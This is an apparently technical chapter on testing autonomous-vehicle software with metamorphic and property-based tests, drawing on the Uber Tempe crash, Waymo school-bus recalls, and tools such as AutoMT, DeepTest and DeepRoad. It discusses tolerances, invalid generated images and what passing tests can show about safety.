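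### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The vehicle's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, her class changed several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Whenever it changed, the software stopped using her tracking history to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road, and forecast at various times that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

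Losing the history has a large effect on a forecast. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, enough to cross a lane. If the software resets her speed to zero, its forecast of her position four seconds ahead is wrong by 5.6 metres, even though it measured her current position correctly.

A persistence check could have flagged the first change of class about five seconds before the impact. At about 20 m/s, the vehicle needed 40 metres to stop with a deceleration of 5 m/s², so it had to start braking two seconds before the impact. In principle, the flag would have come early enough. But a flag does not specify how the planner should respond, and a car that braked whenever an object changed class might brake constantly.

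The check would probably have been more useful before the crash, on recordings from earlier drives. Engineers who found frequent changes of class could have asked how the prediction software handled them. A more specific property would have exposed the fault directly. It would require that when an object's class changes but its measured position continues along the same line, the software must keep its estimates of the object's speed and direction unchanged, within a tolerance.

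The property "a pedestrian detected with confidence must persist" would have passed vacuously throughout the approach, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. A useful check has to cover objects of every class, including "other".

Persistent tracking alone might not have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB, the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. After detecting the emergency, the software also suppressed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control.

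The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their growing complacency contributed to the crash, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

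### Relations taken from traffic rules

Testers can write a persistence property from common sense, but traffic law contains hundreds of conditional duties that differ between countries. AutoMT, the tool by Liang and colleagues that converts traffic rules into metamorphic relations, automates most of the work:

1. The researchers selected 38 distinct rules from Germany's rulebook and 72 from California's.
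2. Three language models each rewrite a rule as a relation with three parts: a type of road, a change to the scene, and the expected behaviour. They choose from a fixed list of terms that the researchers drew up with a language model and two driving experts.
3. Another prompt asks three yes-or-no questions about each version, including whether it is consistent with the rule, and AutoMT keeps the version with the best score.
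4. A vision-language model describes a recorded scene. AutoMT then looks for a relation that suits the road, the weather, and the vehicle's speed and steering, and prefers relations it has used less often.
5. An image editor adds an object or changes the weather, and a video model generates a short sequence from the edited image.

Three testing experts judged whether each relation matched its rule, and they agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of cases for Germany and 94.4% for California. The few relations they rejected mostly lacked a condition. For example, one required the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, even if it was already driving at 30 km/h. Another required the car to keep its current speed at a green light, even if it was stopped. Step 4 of AutoMT is meant to prevent such errors by applying the first relation only to cars above the limit and the second only to moving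 cars.

Producing the altered scenes was harder. Liang and colleagues used 217 clips from Germany and 167 from California, each with ten frames. They counted a generated scene as valid if the road type had not changed, the relation was logically consistent, and the intended change was visible. For comparison, they tested with nine relations written by experts.

| | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
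| Valid scenes, AutoMT | 40.7% | 47.9% |
| Valid scenes, expert relations | 50.4% | 38.8% |
| Scenes with the change visible, AutoMT | 46.4% | 50.2% |
| Violation rate across six models, AutoMT | 9.1–27.8% | 11.6–21.7% |
| Violation rate across six models, expert relations | 4.9–16.3% | 8.9–15.9% |

More than half of AutoMT's scenes were invalid, usually because the intended change was not visible. If the editor fails to draw a red light, the requirement to stop does not apply, so a car that drives on has not violated it. The validity checks also relied on AI models, so they may have missed some invalid scenes.

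The violation rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Liang and colleagues define the rate as a share of follow-up cases, without specifying that the cases must be valid. If the rate includes invalid cases, some violations may come from scenes in which nothing relevant changed. But if every violation came from a valid scene, PilotNet's rate in Germany would be 47% of valid scenes (19.1 / 40.7) rather than 19.1%.

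AutoMT found more violations than the experts' relations did for every model in both regions. One likely reason is that its valid scenes were more varied, with 46 kinds of change compared with nine for the experts' relations. The six models were small research networks that predict speed and steering from low-resolution images, so the violation rates are not evidence about current commercial systems.

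Fifteen licensed drivers then judged whether the model's response was reasonable in 118 valid pairs of scenes. They agreed with AutoMT in 66.2% of cases, which is only moderately better than the roughly 50% expected by chance, given how often AutoMT and the drivers each reported problems. In 14.8% of cases, AutoMT reported a violation where the drivers saw none, for example when a model kept its speed after snow was added to the scene. In the other 19%, the drivers saw a problem that AutoMT missed.

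In one of the missed cases, AutoMT added a red light and the model slowed down without stopping. The traffic rule requires drivers to stop, but AutoMT's list of expected behaviours has only four entries: slow down, turn left, turn right and keep the current speed. The relation was therefore weaker than the rule, and a car could pass the test by slowing down and still drive through the red light.

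### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended while children get on or off. In 2025 and 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly failed to stop.

Waymo's overall record looked good at the time. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the US road-safety regulator's investigation, reports that the fleet had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. So little of that mileage involves stopped school buses that failures around them would hardly affect such a crash figure.

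An incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 prompted the investigation. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. The car would have passed a test that only required it to stop. The property must require the car to stop whenever a school bus has stopped with its signals on, and to stay stopped until the signals are off.

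According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a release dated 20 August that changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. The vehicles already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because their software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

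Waiting for a school bus and keeping out of a priority vehicle's way are both reasonable duties, and a car could pass a separate test of each. The fault appeared only when both conditions seemed to hold at once. A tester therefore needs a rule for which duty comes first, and scenes that combine the two conditions. Waymo's fix gave priority to staying still for the school bus.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of no collisions, but it knew of 12 related citations for events between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. However, miles are the wrong denominator for this property, and citations include only the cases that someone recorded and reported.

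*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety officer, who offered a better denominator, thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Even this may be too broad, since an encounter could include passing a bus that is moving. Calculating the violation rate requires the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped bus with its signals on, which the statement does not give.

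The incidents continued after the update, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 of them, some after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

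The cause in this case was different from the one in the recall. The car drove on because it had received a false answer that the bus's signals were off. If a tester took the condition from the car's own log, this incident might therefore count as a vacuous pass. The bus's cameras independently recorded that the signals were on.

Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents came after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays,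 when few school buses run and the condition rarely arises.

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 also concerned uncommon conditions. According to NHTSA, the software in one could slow the car but then drive it into standing water on faster roads, and the software in the other could drive the car at speed into a closed motorway construction zone. While working on permanent remedies, Waymo added weather restrictions in the first case and limited motorway driving in the second. These restrictions make the car less likely to encounter the dangerous condition but don't improve its response if it does.

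## When a violation is a real fault

A Waymo car that drives past a stopped school bus has plainly done something wrong. A violation on an altered image is weaker evidence, because the error may lie in the test. To conclude that the model is faulty, a tester has to accept four premises:

- The model ought to satisfy the property on this input.
- The tolerance is right, so any larger difference matters.
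- The altered input is valid: it shows something the vehicle could meet, and the alteration changed only what the tester meant to change.
- The difference is larger than the model's ordinary variation between runs.

If each of the four premises held for 90% of violations, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66% of them (0.9⁴).

### Properties that do not apply

A change to an input can matter for one output but not another. When a tester adds snow to an image, a model's steering should stay about the same because the road's shape has not changed, but its planned speed should fall. A test that required both to stay the same would penalise a model for slowing down.

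Changes to an image's geometry are riskier because they can change the correct steering angle. DeepTest, an early tool by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), shifted, rotated and blurred camera images, changed their brightness, and added rain and fog. It checked how these changes affected the steering of three networks from a public competition run by Udacity, an online school. An image shifted sideways resembles the view from a car that has drifted in its lane, and a good driver would steer back. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the correct angle after a large rotation similarly depends on what the image now shows. Deletion tests for prediction models have the same weakness when people disagree about which road users are causal.

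### How much the steering may change

DeepTest reports an error unless

(h − s′)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where h is the human driver's steering angle, s′ is the model's angle on the altered image, MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number the tester chooses. A small λ produces false alarms, because a car can safely steer at slightly different angles. A large one misses faults. The table shows how many errors DeepTest reported across the three networks.

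| λ | Simple alterations | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

The number of violations from simple alterations, such as blur and brightness, depends almost entirely on λ. The number from fog depends on λ much less, which means many of the fog errors must have been large.

DeepTest's headline total of 6,339 errors uses λ = 5 and includes 820 from a search that combined alterations. Even this setting allows large changes in steering angle. One unit on the angle scale is 25 degrees, so the tolerance is √(5 × 0.05) × 25, or 12.5 degrees, for Rambo, a network with an MSE of 0.05, and 17.7 degrees for Epoch, which has an MSE of 0.10. Because the tolerance grows with a model's error, a developer could reduce the number of violations by making the model worse.

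The formula also compares the model's steering on the altered image with the human driver's steering, instead of with the model's own steering on the original image. If Rambo steers 14 degrees too far left on both the original and the foggy image, the test wrongly attributes the error to the fog. If its error changes from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right, the test passes even though the steering changed by 20 degrees.

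For simple alterations, DeepTest applies another filter, counting errors only at settings where the model's average error stays close to its error on the original images. This removes large rotations, for which the original steering angle no longer applies, but it would also remove a brightness change that ruined the steering in every scene.

Tian and his co-authors checked the reported errors by eye and judged 130 of the 6,339 (2%) to be false alarms, because the steering was safe. For the simple alterations, they judged 27 of 330 (8%) to be false alarms. They call this check subjective and approximate, and they were assessing their own tool.

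Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, used a more direct comparison that needs no human steering angle. They counted a violation whenever

|M(x) − M(T(x))| > ε,

where T turns a sunny scene into a rainy or snowy one. They reported the results for four values of ε.

| Model and weather | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
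| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The choice of the tolerance ε affects how the models compare. In rain, Chauffeur has 8% more violations than Rwightman at 10 degrees, but four times as many at 30 degrees. Results at a single tolerance would not show this difference.

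Autumn's count in rain does not change, which suggests that its steering broke down completely. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because Autumn does not use a recurrent network to draw on earlier frames. Alternatively, the test may have caused the breakdown. Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent motion between successive images, while DeepRoad converts each image separately. If the generated raindrops change at random from one frame to the next, Autumn may detect motion that no real camera would record.

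A tester can derive a tolerance from how much room the car has in its lane. Suppose a car is 1.9 metres wide, with 2.8 metres between its axles, in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. It has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. At 10 m/s, a steering error of about 2.6 degrees uses up that room in one second. At 20 m/s, an error of 0.6 degrees is enough. By this standard, a tolerance of 10 degrees is far too loose. But a 10-degree error that lasts a single frame of 0.1 seconds moves the slower car only 3 centimetres sideways before the next output can correct it. The right tolerance therefore depends on speed and on how long an error lasts, which a test on single images can't measure.

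### Invalid images among the failures

Zhang and his co-authors built DeepRoad partly because they found DeepTest's weather unrealistic. The fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph, and the rain was a set of lines drawn over a sharp image, although a wet camera usually produces a blurred one. DeepRoad instead learned rain and snow from YouTube videos, using two competing networks, one that generates images and one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The only evidence that its images are better is a few examples for readers to compare by eye.

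A few invalid images can account for most of the violations. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 images and 50 come out invalid, perhaps because the generator has erased the lane markings. If the model fails on 60% of the invalid images and 2% of the valid ones, 30 of the 49 violations come from invalid images.

| | Images | Failure rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Valid | 950 | 2% | 19 |
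| Total | 1,000 | 4.9% | 49 |

Only 5% of the images are invalid, but they cause 30 of the 49 violations, or 61%. That share rises as the model improves. If the model fails on only 0.5% of the valid images, there are about five real violations and still 30 spurious ones, or 86% of the total.

A large human check of generated test images suggests that such shares are realistic. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people what they saw in images that five test generators had produced to make classifiers fail. Two people saw each image. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both people could recognise it as belonging to the task, and dropped it if they disagreed.

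On average, people rejected 4% of the handwritten digits, 19% of the house numbers and about 12% of the general photographs. They rejected 40% of the images from the worst photograph generator. None of the images were driving scenes, and the photograph sample included only 20 images per generator.

Many of the valid images no longer matched their labels. Each generator altered an image with a known label, such as a 5, and the test kept that label. If the altered image shows a 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the test wrongly reports a failure. Only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit. For one generator, Sinvad, people judged 90% of the house-number images valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Multiplying the two averages (81% valid, 38% of those with the right label) implies that roughly 31% of the reported house-number failures were real errors.

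Generated driving scenes can have the same problem. A generator may turn a summer road into a realistic winter one but add a slight bend, so the old steering angle is no longer correct. A tool that searches for failures makes this more likely, because changing the correct angle is an easy way to make the model's output differ from the old angle.

In the example above, the tester can find the 30 spurious violations by checking only the 49 violations by hand, rather than every image, which would be slow. To correct the violation rate, she also needs to check a sample of the passes, since invalid images can pass too.

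Automatic validators can help with larger sets. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested compress and reconstruct each image, and reject it if the reconstruction is poor. A poor reconstruction usually means that the image differs from the training data. The validators agreed with people in 78% of cases. However, they rejected about two thirds of one generator's digits, mostly because the background was not fully black, although people could read most of them. They also accepted every generated photograph, including some that people found meaningless. Rejecting unfamiliar images is a particular risk in driving tests, where the aim is often to see how a model handles unfamiliar scenes.

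### Diffusion models and digital twins

Newer tools mostly alter images with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, often guided by a text instruction. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to do this. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method. The best was inpainting, which keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. The simulator supplied the exact outline of the road, which a tester working with real photographs would have to estimate.

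The other methods can change the road itself, so Baresi and his co-authors added a validator that extracts the road from both images and compares the shapes. They report false positives as low as 3%, and a correlation of 0.63 between the validator's scores and human judgements. This validator suits lane-keeping because the shape of the road determines the steering. It would not detect a generator turning a red light green, so a test of behaviour at traffic lights also needs a check on the lights.

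Diffusion models take seconds per image and can make successive frames look quite different. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a faster network to imitate their output and ran it inside a simulator, so that the altered images affect the driving. In 108 simulations, four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times, 20 times as often as under the simulator's own conditions. Leaving the road is a clear failure, which can be identified without setting a tolerance for steering angles. The images still have to be valid, and the simulated snow changed the view but not the tyres' grip.

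Ratings of edited real driving scenes vary widely. The 118 cases from AutoMT averaged 3.61 out of 5, a full point below the object removals in the study of VLA reasons, and Liang and colleagues found only fair agreement among the raters. The two studies asked raters different questions, so the comparison is rough, but filling in background may well be easier than adding a convincing pedestrian.

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) measured false alarms by checking whether a crash followed each alarm. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a vehicle and its surroundings. The researchers used a diffusion model to alter simulator images, for example by adding snow, and raised an alarm when the driving model's output changed too much.

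| Method | Crash cases with an alarm | Safe cases with an alarm | Share of alarms followed by a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, snow | 141 of 196 (72%) | 72 of 480 (15%) | 66% |
| DeepRoad | 44 of 196 (22%) | 250 of 3,901 (6.4%) | 15% |

The diffusion method's fourfold lead in the last column is inflated, because DeepRoad had eight times as many safe cases in which to raise a false alarm. If the diffusion method had raised alarms in 15% of 3,901 safe cases, it would have produced 585 false alarms, and only 19% of its alarms would have preceded a crash. Its real advantage is catching three times as many crashes as DeepRoad. An alarm without a crash may also be correct, since the driving model may have steered badly on an empty road.

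### Differences between runs

Even a tolerance that allows for a model's ordinary variation produces some false alarms. If that variation exceeds the tolerance 5% of the time, a model with no fault will produce about 50 violations in 1,000 comparisons.

The tester can rerun each violating pair with new random numbers. Chance alone would produce a violation in each of three runs for only one pair in 8,000 (0.05³), so a violation that keeps recurring is probably real.

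A violation that disappears when the test is rerun may still be a real fault. A planner that drives at a pedestrian in one run out of twenty is dangerous, even though the average difference between runs may look normal. Rerunning shows whether altering the input caused the change in output, but the tester has to look at the output itself to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Limits based on human perception

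Even a valid image can be too hard to interpret. Dense enough fog hides a car from everyone, so it makes no sense to require a camera model to find it. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed requiring a model to tolerate any image change that does not impair human performance.

A violation is most clearly a real fault when people can't see the change to the input. Hu and her co-authors added noise to a street image, far below the level that would be visible according to a model of human vision. The detector YOLOv4 then classified a sign as a traffic light and detected a car it had previously missed. This was a single image, but it is hard to dispute that the detections should have stayed the same, because invisible noise doesn't change what is in the street.

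For visible changes, the limit has to come from an experiment. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, ran one with about 2,000 people:

1. They chose eight alterations that could cause a hazard, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness.
2. They measured the size of each change as Δ = 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original image's information survives. If people could not see the change, or it improved the image, Δ was 0.
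3. They showed people original and altered images for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether there was a car.
4. They sorted the answers by Δ and found the point at which accuracy fell significantly. For frost, this was 0.84.
5. They tested models on images altered up to that point. A model's accuracy on these had to be at least as high as on the originals.

A second version of the requirement needs no labels. Its limit is the point at which people begin to change their answers, which is 0.91 for frost. Up to that limit, the model's answers must stay as consistent as they are under the slightest changes.

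None of the 13 models passed with 95% confidence, but the test did not show that all 13 were faulty. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, accuracy under noise fell by 0.45 percentage points with a standard error of 0.61, which could easily be chance. A model passed only if there was strong evidence that its accuracy did not fall, so a model that was exactly as accurate on altered images would fail 95% of the time. That standard is reasonable for a safety claim but a poor way to count faults. The evidence of faults was stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, because their accuracy fell by 0.8 to 8 points.

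The limits apply only to the kind of image and task in the experiment. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Finding a car in a still photograph is much easier than finding a distant pedestrian from a moving vehicle. Blur that leaves a nearby car obvious may erase a pedestrian 40 pixels tall, and a single Δ for the whole image does not distinguish the two cases. The method does not yet cover changes such as different clothes on a pedestrian or a shadow across part of an object. Hu and colleagues leave object detection to future work.

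A more basic objection to limits based on human sight is that sensors and people fail differently. Lidar supplies its own light, so a lidar model should still work when it is too dark for a human driver to see, and a human-based limit would be too lenient there. Human sight can't be used to set a limit for stray lidar points, because people do not see in point clouds.

Cameras can also fail to capture what people at the scene would see. If low sun turns part of an image pure white, no model can recover a pedestrian from those pixels, although a driver shading her eyes might see him. People judging the camera image would rightly excuse the model, but the vehicle has still missed a pedestrian whom a human driver could have avoided. The remedy is a better camera or a second sensor.

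Human perception is therefore most useful as a minimum standard for camera models. If people can easily find the pedestrian in the altered image but the model can't, the tester has good grounds to call the violation a fault. Even if people can't find the pedestrian, the vehicle may need to slow down.

### Ranking violations by consequence

A violation rate counts a bounding box that moves 10 centimetres the same as a pedestrian who disappears from the output, provided both changes exceed the tolerance. To decide what to fix first, a tester can estimate how each violation would affect the vehicle's driving.

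Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. It starts to brake once the detector reports the obstacle.

| Violation | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Box of a stopped car 40 metres ahead moves by 10 centimetres | 40 metres | Stops in time |
| Pedestrian 60 metres ahead disappears for 1 second | 45 metres | Stops in time |
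| Pedestrian 30 metres ahead disappears for 0.1 seconds | 28.5 metres | Stops in time |
| Pedestrian 30 metres ahead disappears for 1 second | 15 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 8.7 m/s |

A one-second failure to detect a pedestrian is harmless at 60 metres but could be fatal at 30. Tests on single frames don't measure how long a failure lasts, so the tester has to run the detector on a sequence or assume a duration.

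Ranking violations by speed at impact gives a phantom obstacle a score of zero, even though a car that brakes hard for one may be hit from behind. The ranking therefore also needs a measure of unnecessary braking. Running the planner on both outputs, as PKL does, covers missed obstacles, phantom obstacles, and small shifts that move an object out of the vehicle's lane. The tester should repeat the ranking when the planner changes.

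The frequency of a fault matters as well as its severity. A moderate fault that appears whenever it rains may cause more harm than a severe one that requires a rare combination of events. The number of violating test images is a poor guide to how often a fault will occur on the road, because the tester chose how many rainy images to make.

The number of violations also differs from the number of faults. Of DeepTest's 6,339 errors, 4,112 came from one network in fog, and they may well share a single cause. Retraining can fix many such errors at once. When Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images, its mean squared error in fog fell from 0.18 to 0.10. But as with MultiTest's rendered cars, the training and test images had the same artificial effect, so only a test in real fog would show whether the fault was gone.

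## What passing the tests says about the safety of the vehicle

Suppose the developers have fixed every real fault they found, and their models now pass all the property tests. The vehicle's safety follows from these results only if the tests covered the conditions in which it will drive, the properties covered the behaviour that matters, consistent outputs were also correct, and components that pass separately work safely together.

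This matters more when nobody is at the wheel. A driverless taxi is at Level 4 on the usual scale of driving automation, which Tang and colleagues describe. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is meant for) and must also handle its own failures.

### The violation rate after n passes

Suppose a model violates a property in a share p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently and at random from the operational design domain. The probability that she sees no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, she can reject the value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value she cannot reject satisfies

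(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

After 3,000 tests without a violation, the true violation rate could still be 0.1%. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 36 violations an hour. Lowering this upper limit to one violation an hour takes 108,000 tests without a violation, and lowering it to one in 1,000 hours takes 108 million. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the tests cannot show this.

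Frames from the same recording are not independent. If a detector finds a cyclist in one frame, it will probably find her a tenth of a second later, so the second frame adds little evidence. When a tester takes m frames from each recording, and the results within a recording have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent tests is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 3,000 frames from 100 recordings, m is 30. If ρ is 0.5, the frames are equivalent to about 194 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1.5%. If the frames in each recording always pass or fail together, they are equivalent to only 100, and the limit is 3%.

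The danger also depends on how the violations cluster. Thirty-six violations an hour could be 36 separate frames in which a pedestrian disappears, or one gap of 3.6 seconds. A tracker can easily bridge a gap of one frame, but a car at 15 m/s travels 54 metres in 3.6 seconds. *PEM* (2023), which models perception errors for simulated tests, also notes that the usual detection scores miss this timing.

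Even a lasting violation may not lead to a crash, because the missed pedestrian may be walking away from the road or the car may be slowing down for another reason. If one violation in 100 involves someone in the car's path, and one in 100 of those lasts long enough to matter, then 36 violations an hour would include about one dangerous violation every 280 hours. Both shares are invented, and a developer would have to measure them for her own vehicle.

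Even a property about collisions can fail when there is no crash. The nuScenes collision check wrongly flagged 2% of human drivers' paths as collisions when its grid squares were 0.5 metres wide, and 3% when Zhai and colleagues widened them to 0.6 metres.

### Rare conditions and missing properties

A random sample of ordinary driving contains few of the hardest scenes. If rain at night makes up 0.5% of a vehicle's driving, 3,000 random tests include about 15 such scenes. If all 15 pass, the violation rate on rainy nights could still be as high as 18%. That rate is compatible with the overall limit of 0.1%, because it would add 0.09% (18% of 0.5%) to the overall violation rate.

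The tester can draw a separate sample for each condition, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light, six types of road and five ranges of speed make 600 combinations. At 3,000 tests each, she would need 1.8 million tests. She can reduce this number by focusing on the combinations where a fault would do the most harm, but then she needs a reason to believe the others are less dangerous.

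The 3/n limit does not apply to tests that a search tool has picked. A search that finds no violations may be stronger evidence than the same number of random tests, because the search targets violations, but it may also have covered the wrong region. In either case, the tester cannot use the result to calculate a violation rate for ordinary driving.

Testing more properties does not necessarily require more scenes. If a tester checks 20 properties on each of 3,000 independent scenes and finds no violation, the 0.1% limit applies to the share of scenes that violate at least one of the 20. The limit does not cover properties she did not test.

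A test suite may lack a property for something the designers also overlooked. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and testers who also overlooked them would have had no reason to write a property about them. Traffic rules and crash reports are useful sources of properties partly because they don't depend on the designers' assumptions.

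Testers also focus on some modules more than others. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners and researchers, 75% of participants tested individual modules of multi-module systems. Of these, 70% tested perception, 65% tested planning, and 27% tested control. Only a quarter of those testing modules worked in industry, so the figures mostly describe research.

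### Consistent mistakes

Suppose a camera frame shows two parked cars and a pedestrian in dark clothes, 25 metres ahead. The tester makes the sky a little greyer and runs the detector again.

| | Objects in the scene | Objects the detector reports |
|---|---|---|
| Source case | Two cars, one pedestrian | Two cars |
| Follow-up case | Two cars, one pedestrian | Two cars |

A detector can miss the same pedestrian in both the original image and the altered one. If its output is the same for both, it passes the invariance test. It also passes a test that requires it to keep every object it found in the original, and it vacuously passes a test that requires detected pedestrians to persist, because it detected none. The tester could catch the error by removing the pedestrian from the image and requiring the list of detected objects to change, but only if she knows the pedestrian is there.

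Invariance tests can overlook most of a detector's errors because they count only the scenes where its output differs between the original and altered versions. Suppose 1,000 scenes each contain one pedestrian, and the detector misses the pedestrian in both versions of 20 scenes, only in the original of three, and only in the altered version of five. The test would find eight violations, although the detector missed a pedestrian in 28 scenes. If a developer changed the detector so that it missed all 28 pedestrians in both versions, the violation rate would fall to zero even though the detector had become worse.

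Labels and properties are much more useful together. If a person confirms that the detector's output is right for the original scene, and the right answer does not change when the sky turns grey, an unchanged output is right for the altered scene too. With 1,000 labelled frames and 20 valid alterations of each, a tester can check 20,000 more outputs without further labelling. This works only if the alterations are valid, and if the test allows the output to change slightly, a small error in the original can grow by as much as that tolerance.

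### From component errors to collisions

The rest of the vehicle can mask an error in one component. A tracker can keep following a pedestrian that the detector misses for one frame, a planner can correct its path when the next frame arrives, and a second sensor can detect what the first missed.

Combining sensors involves a trade-off between missed objects and phantoms. Suppose a camera model and a lidar model each miss 1% of pedestrians and report a phantom in 1% of frames, and their errors are independent. If the software accepts an object that either model reports, it misses only 0.01% of pedestrians but has phantoms in about 2% of frames. If it requires both models to agree, it misses about 2% of pedestrians but has phantoms in only 0.01% of frames. However, the errors may not be independent. If heavy rain causes both models to miss the same pedestrians, accepting reports from either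 model does not help detect them.

The vehicle can also amplify an error. In the repainted van example, the van's reported position moved by 0.3 metres, within the tolerance of 0.5 metres. If the same shift occurred between two successive frames, 0.1 seconds apart, simple software would calculate that the parked van was moving at 3 m/s. A forecast based on that speed would be wrong by 9 metres after three seconds. Most trackers smooth their speed estimates to prevent this, but smoothing makes them slower to react when a parked van pulls out.

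In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in one module cause the whole system to fail. They repeated 100 simulated scenarios that Pylot, an academic driving system, had completed normally, this time adding random errors to the output of one module. They resized or shifted the boxes around detected objects to test perception, and moved points on the paths to test prediction and planning. The table gives the share of runs that failed, averaged over three repetitions, with the maximum error size in brackets.

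| Module | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% (10%) | 6% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
| Prediction | 1% (0.1 metres) | 17% (0.5 metres) | 45% (1 metre) |
| Planning | 3% (0.1 metres) | 15% (0.2 metres) | 31% (0.5 metres) |

Most of the errors did not cause Pylot to fail, so a violation in one component often has no effect on safety. However, a forecast would pass an invariance test with a tolerance of 0.5 metres if every point on it moved by less than that, and the table shows that errors of up to 0.5 metres caused failures in 17% of runs. Testers should therefore use closed-loop results to set the tolerance, rather than choosing a distance that looks small.

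The rates are uncertain, ranging from 9% to 29% between repetitions for the largest perception errors. Random errors may also partly cancel out over successive frames, whereas consistent ones, such as a detector always placing a lorry too far away, do not.

Some failures happen only when several modules make errors. Wang and his co-authors ran two existing search tools on Pylot for six hours each. The first found 98 failures, 47 of which did not come from a single module, and the second found 265, of which 190 did not. In these cases, several modules had usually made errors before the collision. Testing each module with perfect input from the others would miss such combinations.

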